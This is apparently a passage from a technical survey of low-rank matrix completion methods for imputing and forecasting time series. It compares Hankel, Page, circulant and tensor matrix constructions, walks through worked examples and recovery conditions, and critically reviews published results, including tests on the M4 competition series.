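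Chakraborty and colleagues tested imputation under ideal conditions, using 19 noise-free values of a growing wave. They deleted some values at random and completed the series with the correct rank of 2. When they deleted each value with probability 0.5, the total error was 0.0014. When the probability was 0.7, which leaves about six values on average, the error was 0.058. Four numbers determine a series of rank 2, so in principle six exact values are usually enough. The test confirms that the algorithm can find the answer when a simple one exists, but it provides little evidence of how well it works on real data.

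### A comparison with five imputation methods

Poudevigne and Jones (2024) made the broadest comparison of imputation methods in *Time-series imputation using low-rank matrix completion*. They used three data sets: a simulated autoregressive series, a simulated system of seven related series, and 315 daily measurements of the coronavirus in Welsh wastewater. They removed between 10% and 70% of the values at random, ten times at each level. They compared low-rank matrix completion with linear interpolation, two kinds of curve fitting, a moving average, and Kalman smoothing, which estimates the missing values from a statistical model of the series.

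They scored the trend and the short-term fluctuations separately, and the results were mixed:

| Data | Trend | Fluctuations |
|---|---|---|
| Single autoregressive series | best of the six | good, but not the best |
| Seven related series | good | average |
| Wastewater | poor | best of the six |

Poudevigne and Jones concluded that the method is competitive and shows promise for restoring sharp peaks, which interpolation tends to miss. The completed wastewater series looked realistic.

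But the fluctuation score compares only the typical size of the fluctuations in the true and completed series, so a method can score well even if its peaks are in the wrong places. A method that added random numbers of the right size to a smooth curve could get a perfect score. Linear interpolation is almost bound to score badly because it draws straight lines through the gaps. An ordinary RMSE for the missing values would have shown whether the realistic peaks were also accurate.

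The single autoregressive series may also have favoured completion. If its coefficients of 0.1, −0.3 and 0.9 apply to the last three values in that order, the series contains a wave that has a period of about 3.2 steps and never dies out. Such a series is much closer to low rank than most autoregressive series.

Poudevigne and Jones chose their settings on the same wastewater data they used in the comparison, but ran the competing methods with default settings. A nearly square matrix gave the best score for fluctuations but made little difference to the trend. They also got better results when the completed series had to stay very close to the observed values. This agrees with the wine forecasts, where keeping the observed values fixed worked best.

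The study included no forecasting, and its results don't carry over to forecasts. Even with 70% of the values missing at random, the average gap is only about 3.3 values long, and nearly every gap has an observation at each end.

### The lack of a larger test

No one appears to have published a test of single-series Hankel completion on a large collection of series, or independently replicated the forecasts described here. Gillard took part in every study that applied completion to accidental deaths or wine sales. Chakraborty and colleagues reused the cow temperature data, but with a different method and penalty. Gillard and Usevich noted in 2022 that forecasting practitioners had not yet adopted these techniques.

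Shu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a larger test, and they report better results than other tensor methods on network traffic, road traffic and temperature fields. Their method uses a modified Hankel construction to complete many related series together, so it can draw on information that a forecaster with one series doesn't have.

Even the existing data would allow a better test. The accidental-deaths series has 78 months, so a forecaster who needs at least 48 to fit a model has 25 possible starting points for a six-month forecast. The forecaster could choose $\alpha$, $\tau$ and the window length using the earlier starting points, then keep them fixed and measure the error on the later ones. The same procedure should apply to SSA, ARAR and last year's values, so that no method gets more tuning than the others.

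One set of forecasts avoids the problem of hindsight. Butcher and Gillard used 97 months of global temperatures, up to June 2014, to forecast the next 36 months with several window lengths. They submitted the article in January 2015, when most of those months were still in the future, and gave the forecasts without comment. The temperatures are now known, so anyone could check the forecasts.

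## What changes if a different matrix is filled in?

The forecaster can write the series into a matrix that isn't Hankel. Circulant matrices come with a guarantee for seasonal patterns that don't decay, but they treat the series as a loop, so they forecast trends badly. Page matrices make noise easier to analyse but need a much longer record. One method based on circulant matrices has been tested on 100,000 series, while Hankel completion hasn't had a large test.

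Here is the series 1, 2, 3, 4 in all three forms:

$$\underset{\text{Hankel}}{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}} \qquad \underset{\text{Page}}{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}} \qquad \underset{\text{circulant}}{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 & 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 & 1 & 4 \\ 4 & 3 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}$$

The columns of the Hankel matrix overlap. The columns of a **Page matrix** are consecutive, non-overlapping blocks of the series, so every value appears once. Each column of a **circulant matrix** shifts the previous column down one place and moves its last value to the top. If the line continues to 5, 6, 7 and so on, the Hankel and Page matrices never exceed rank 2, but the circulant matrix always has full rank.

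### Circulant matrices

Liu and Zhang forecast by minimising the nuclear norm of a circulant matrix, a method they call convolution nuclear norm minimisation. The matrix has $n + m$ rows, and the user chooses how many columns, $K$, to keep.

If the forecaster keeps all $n + m$ columns, the singular values are the sizes of the series' Fourier coefficients. The coefficients measure how much of the series comes from its average level and from each wave that fits into it a whole number of times, so the rank is the number of frequencies present. A series with period 12 gives a matrix of rank at most 12 if 12 divides $n + m$.

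If the observations are 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 and there is one value to forecast, the correct continuation is 3, which uses two of the six frequencies, one for the average and one for the alternation. An error of $e$ in the forecast changes every Fourier coefficient by $|e|$. The four unused coefficients grow from 0 to $|e|$, and the other two can shrink by at most $|e|$ each. The nuclear norm therefore rises by at least $2|e|$, so 3 is the only minimiser.

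Liu and Zhang proved a general version for exact data. The method recovers the future if

$$m < \frac{K}{4\mu r} ,$$

where $r$ is the rank of the circulant matrix and $\mu$ measures how unevenly its content is spread over its rows and columns. For a pure wave, $\mu$ is 1. The condition can hold only if the series consists of an average level and a few waves that each fit into its $n + m$ values a whole number of times. The roots must then have absolute value 1, whereas the Hankel theorems for series with several components require them to be close to zero.

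The condition also requires a long record. For a forecast of the next twelve months of an annual pattern of rank 12, the theorem requires 48 years of data if all the columns are used. Extending the argument about 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 to several missing values reduces this to 24 years, while minimising the rank of a Hankel matrix requires only 24 months. The method can succeed without the guarantee, as it does for 1, 3, 1, 3, 1. But in simulations with 1,000 values and up to 19 waves, the share of the series that it could forecast shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of waves, as the theorem suggests.

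There is also a guarantee for noisy data, but it is very loose. If the observed values are within $\tau$ of the truth, the error of the whole completed series is at most $(1+\sqrt2)(38\sqrt K + 2)\,\tau$. With 48 columns, this bound is about $640\tau$.

### Why the loop suits seasons and not trends

With a full circulant matrix, the method forecasts 2 instead of 4 for the observations 1, 2, 3. The nuclear norm of the matrix is 12 with a forecast of 2 and about 17.7 with 4. A circulant matrix treats the series as a loop, so the first observation follows the forecast. A forecast of 4 would create a sudden drop from 4 to 1, which a forecast of 2 avoids by bringing the series down in steps of 1.

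Even a perfectly seasonal series causes trouble if its end is joined to its start and the total length isn't a multiple of the seasonal period. The accidental-deaths series has 72 observed months and 6 to forecast, and 78 isn't a multiple of 12. The forecaster could drop the first six months to reduce the total to 72.

Liu and Zhang forecast two real series, 100 years of sunspot numbers and 96 years of water levels in Lake Michigan. An autoregressive moving-average model, hand-tuned on the sunspots, forecast them most accurately but did poorly on the lake with the same settings. The circulant method gave reasonable forecasts of both. Choosing $K$ well improved its forecasts slightly, and half the length of the series is usually a suitable value.

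They also predicted the last 6 frames of a 62-frame video of a bus passing along a highway. They measured accuracy by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises by 10 points when the mean squared error falls to a tenth. The circulant method scored 24.6 on the first missing frame, 21.6 on the third and 30.3 on the sixth. A neural network's score fell steadily from 20.2 to 11.8.

Unusually, the forecast is most accurate at the longest horizon. This is because the loop places the sixth missing frame next to the first frame of the video, and the road probably looks much the same before the bus arrives and after it leaves. The method was therefore filling a gap with known frames on both sides, which is easier than forecasting.

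### Learning a transformation first

Liu (2021), in *Time Series Forecasting via Learning Convolutionally Low-Rank Models*, tried to remove the restriction to seasonal series by transforming the series before building the circulant matrix. A suitable transformation always exists, since a rotation can turn any nonzero list of numbers into a constant list, whose circulant matrix has rank 1. But finding that rotation requires the future values, so the method has to learn one from the past:

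1. Cut the past into overlapping stretches, each as long as the series to be completed. Placed side by side, they form a Hankel matrix.
2. Split this matrix into a low-rank part, which contains mostly trend and season, and a part with few nonzero entries, which contains mostly sudden changes.
3. Find a transformation that turns each stretch into a list made mostly of zeros.
4. Add a second transformation that turns the few remaining numbers into a few waves.
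5. Complete the series by minimising the nuclear norm of the circulant matrix of its transformed values, with a penalty for changing the observations.

The recovery condition keeps the same form, but $r$ is now the rank after the transformation, and $\mu$ also depends on the transformation. The forecaster can't check the condition, because a transformation that simplifies every past stretch may not simplify the one that contains the future. Liu says this is probably the most difficult part of forecasting.

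### The test on 100,000 series

Liu tested both methods on the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition. The table gives the RMSE as a percentage of the average size of the true values:

| Method | Hourly | Daily | Monthly | Yearly | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 45.9 | 3.8 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 44.7 | 3.8 | 18.5 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
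| Circulant | 17.8 | 5.8 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 21.3 |
| Circulant with learned transformation | 15.6 | 4.6 | 16.1 | 17.1 | 15.2 |

As the theory predicts, the plain circulant method did very well on hourly series, many of which have a daily cycle, and very badly on yearly series, which have no season and often have a trend. The learned transformation recovered most of the lost accuracy on yearly series.

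The hourly comparison makes both circulant methods look better than they are, because neither simple method in the table allows for a daily cycle. Repeating the previous day's 24 values would have been a fairer baseline.

The learned method's best results also depended on adding the forecasts of simpler methods, such as exponential smoothing and straight-line fits, to the stretches it learned from. With these forecasts, it scored 13.24 on sMAPE, the competition's own percentage error. When it learned only from each series' own past, it scored 16.76, which is worse than the 14.21 from repeating the last value. Short series account for much of the difference the added forecasts made. On the 45,352 series longer than ten times the forecast horizon, the scores were 8.69 with them and 9.63 without.

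The evidence supports the method mainly as a way of combining forecasts, and even in that role it was far from the best available. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), who organised the M4 competition, reported an sMAPE of 11.37 for the winner. Liu also set some of the method's tuning rules using 10,000 of the same M4 series.

A second test used several hundred series from the Time Series Data Library (the article gives the number as both 452 and 542), all longer than ten times the horizon. The learned method had an sMAPE of 22.3. The plain circulant method came second with 25.0, followed by a recurrent neural network with 25.5 and exponential smoothing with 26.8.

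### Interval forecasts

In April 2026, Zhu, Yu and colleagues extended the learned method to give a range for each future value in *Convolutionally Low-Rank Models with Modified Quantile Regression for Interval Time Series Forecasting*. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time.

To find the upper limit of the forecast interval, the method replaces the squared misfit with a penalty that is 39 times as heavy when a fitted value is too low as when it is too high. The lower limit is as far below the ordinary forecast as the upper limit is above it. The method then holds back the most recent observations, forecasts them, and uses the errors to set how much to widen the interval.

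On M4, the intervals' average coverage (how often they contained the true value) was 0.18 percentage points from the target, compared with 4.35 points for automatic exponential smoothing. On a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses, where lower is better, the new method scored 16.4, exponential smoothing 18.3, and the winner of the original competition 12.2.

Results on two other collections were mixed. The method had the best score on electricity use, at 8.1 against 9.0 for the best neural network. On road traffic, it scored 12.2, and two neural networks did better, at 10.0 and 11.4.

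Much of the improvement comes from a change that lacks a sound justification. One step of the algorithm should take the median of three numbers, but Zhu and colleagues take the mean. They justify this by saying that the median is discontinuous, but it changes continuously with the three numbers. With the mean, the algorithm no longer solves the stated minimisation problem, yet the M4 score improved from 18.5 to 16.4.

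Good average coverage also doesn't mean that each interval is reliable, because intervals that are too wide for some series can offset ones that are too narrow for others. The two limits are equally far from the forecast, so the method can't represent a series that is more likely to jump up than down.

### Page matrices

Most theorems about estimating a low-rank matrix from noisy entries assume that the noise is independent across entries. A Hankel matrix violates this assumption because it repeats measurements. With a window length of 24, one measurement error in the middle of the accidental-deaths series appears in 24 cells. A Page matrix contains each measurement only once, so independent errors in the series remain independent in the matrix.

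In *Model Agnostic Time Series Analysis via Matrix Estimation* (2018), Agarwal, Amjad and colleagues used Page matrices for this reason. They assumed that each observation equals an underlying value plus independent noise of bounded variance, and that some observations may be missing at random. The underlying series doesn't have to follow a linear recurrence. They proved that the Page matrix is also close to low rank for many other series, including $\log t$, $\sqrt t$ and $\cos(\sin t)$.

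They don't forecast by filling in a corner. If the series 1, 2, 3, 4 continues in a Page matrix with two rows, the next two values form a new column that is completely blank:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & ? \\ 2 & 4 & ? \end{pmatrix}$$

Minimising the nuclear norm would fill that column with zeros, as it does with a blank row in an ordinary table. Agarwal and colleagues instead look for a rule that predicts the last row from the rows above. For the line 1 to 6 in three rows, the matrix is

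$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 2 & 5 \\ 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row is twice the second row minus the first. Applying the same rule to the latest two values, 5 and 6, gives the forecast 2 × 6 − 5 = 7.

With noisy data, ordinary regression estimates this rule badly, because errors in the upper rows tend to pull its coefficients towards zero. The method therefore removes noise from the upper rows with a low-rank approximation before fitting the rule. It leaves the last row out of the approximation so that errors in that row can't affect the values used to predict it.

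Agarwal and colleagues proved error bounds for filling gaps and forecasting with records of finite length. These bounds imply that the mean squared forecast error falls to zero as the record grows, if the noise-removal method is accurate enough in every row. *On Multivariate Singular Spectrum Analysis and its Variants*, a later paper by Agarwal, Alomar and Shah, gives a bound for a single series of $n$ observations that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as much data roughly halves it. This error is measured from the underlying value, since no method can predict the independent noise in a future observation.

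These guarantees cover noise, which the exact Hankel theorems don't, but the regression needs a longer record. To determine a recurrence of order $r$ from exact data, it needs $r$ columns of $r + 1$ values, or $r(r+1)$ observations, while a Hankel matrix needs only $2r$. For an annual pattern of rank 12, that is 156 months instead of 24.

The number of rows also matters more than it does in a Hankel matrix. If the series 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 is cut into pairs, every column is (1, 3), and the fitted regression multiplies the first value by three to get the second. The latest value is 3, so the forecast is 9. With three rows, the columns are (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 3), and the regression correctly forecasts 1. A forecaster who wants columns as long as the season can shift where the columns start so that the next value falls in the last row.

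In experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found their method more accurate than standard software, including R packages, when observations were missing or very noisy. On simulated data, they specified the correct type of model for the competing software but not for their own method. The method also recovered the changing average rate behind random counts without information about how the counts arose.

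Assuming independent noise is restrictive, because a warm day or a good month for sales often affects the next one. In *SAMoSSA*, Alomar, Dahleh and colleagues (2023) allow the noise to follow a stable autoregressive model. They use a Page matrix to estimate the trend and seasonal pattern, fit an autoregressive model to what remains, and add the two forecasts. They prove a finite-sample bound and report that modelling the noise reduced errors by 5% to 37% on benchmark data. This partly addresses the random-walk problem described earlier, because the forecast can now depend on the latest shock as well as on the long-run pattern. However, the bound doesn't cover a random walk, which isn't stable.

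### Several series at once

Related series can help to forecast one another if they follow the same recurrence. Suppose that one product's sales are 1, 2, 4, 8 and a new product has sold 3 units in its first month. Placing their matrices side by side gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 4 & 3 \\ 2 & 4 & 8 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank is 1 only if $x = 6$. A single observation of the new product is enough because the other product supplies the growth rate, but the forecast will be wrong if the new product grows at a different rate.

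Multivariate SSA stacks Hankel or Page matrices in this way. For $N$ series of $n$ observations each that share a small number of underlying patterns, Agarwal, Alomar and Shah proved that the error bound for stacked Page matrices falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{\min(N, n)\,n}$. The bound for sixteen such series is therefore about a quarter of the bound for one, if each has at least sixteen observations.

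Liu found a smaller gain from joining related series in the learned circulant method. On 20 groups of series, the average error fell from 21.8% to 17.7%. The errors varied so much between groups, with standard deviations of 33 and 22 points, that 20 groups are too few to establish the size of the gain.

### Exact recovery with a tensor

A tensor is a table with more than two dimensions, such as temperatures by month, latitude and longitude. Shu and colleagues write the series at each location into a matrix that they call Hankel, but it wraps around:

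$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 & 4 \\ 2 & 3 & 4 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 & 1 & 2 \\ 4 & 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the circulant matrix with its rows and columns reordered and its entries multiplied by a constant, so for a single series the method is the same as Liu and Zhang's. For many locations, the method applies a Fourier transform across them, which produces as many matrices as there are locations, and minimises the average of their nuclear norms.

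The recovery theorem allows gaps anywhere, as long as every location has enough observations. It does cover a missing block at the end of the series. With exact data, the method recovers the next $m$ time steps at every location if

$$m < \frac{K}{2\mu r (r_s + 1)} ,$$

where $r$ is the largest rank among the transformed matrices, $r_s$ is the sum of their ranks and $\mu$ again measures uneven spread. Low rank comes from smoothness or periodicity over time, and the series has to be smooth across the join between its end and its beginning too. In the matrix above, the drop from 4 to 1 accounts for three quarters of the total squared change around the loop.

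The sum $r_s$ makes this condition nearly impossible to meet when there are many locations. Shu and colleagues forecast sea-surface temperatures in the Pacific on a grid of 30 by 84 points, which gives 2,520 transformed matrices. Each adds at least 1 to $r_s$ unless it is exactly zero. $K$ would have to exceed 5,000 to guarantee a forecast of even one month, but the test used $K = 20$. The theorem shows that exact recovery is possible in principle, but it can't explain why the method worked on these data.

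The forecasts were nevertheless better than those of the other tensor methods tested. The data covered 60 months, and the table gives the RMSE for different numbers of missing months at the end:

| Method | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Hankel matrices in every dimension | 1.85 | 2.39 | 2.81 | 3.29 |
| Liu and Zhang's circulant method | 1.56 | 2.06 | 2.22 | 2.27 |
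| Shu and colleagues' tensor method | 1.34 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 1.72 |

The dates suit a loop very well. The record covers exactly five years, from January 1970 to December 1974, so joining its ends puts the last missing month, December 1974, next to January 1970. There is no comparison with the temperature in the same month a year earlier, which would show how much the method adds beyond the annual cycle.

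When the two ends of a series don't match, Shu and colleagues add a mirror image, so that 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1. In three tests on gaps in computer-network traffic, this reduced the RMSE by 8% to 23%. Mirroring doesn't solve the problem of trends, however. For the observations 1, 2, 3, it changes the forecast from 2 to about 0.6, further from the correct value of 4.

The table compares the structures. The conditions for exact forecasts all assume data without noise.

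| Matrix | How it is built | What is proved about forecasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hankel | overlapping stretches | exact for one exponential that decays or grows slowly, or several that decay fast | errors repeat across many cells |
| Page | separate blocks | error falls to zero as the record grows, even with independent noise | needs a long record |
| Circulant | the series shifted around a loop | exact if $m < K/(4\mu r)$ | trends, and periods that don't fit the loop |
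| Learned circulant | the same, after a transformation | the same condition on the transformed series | the transformation may not suit the future |
| Wrapped tensor | one loop for each location | exact if $m < K/(2\mu r(r_s+1))$ | condition too strict for large grids |
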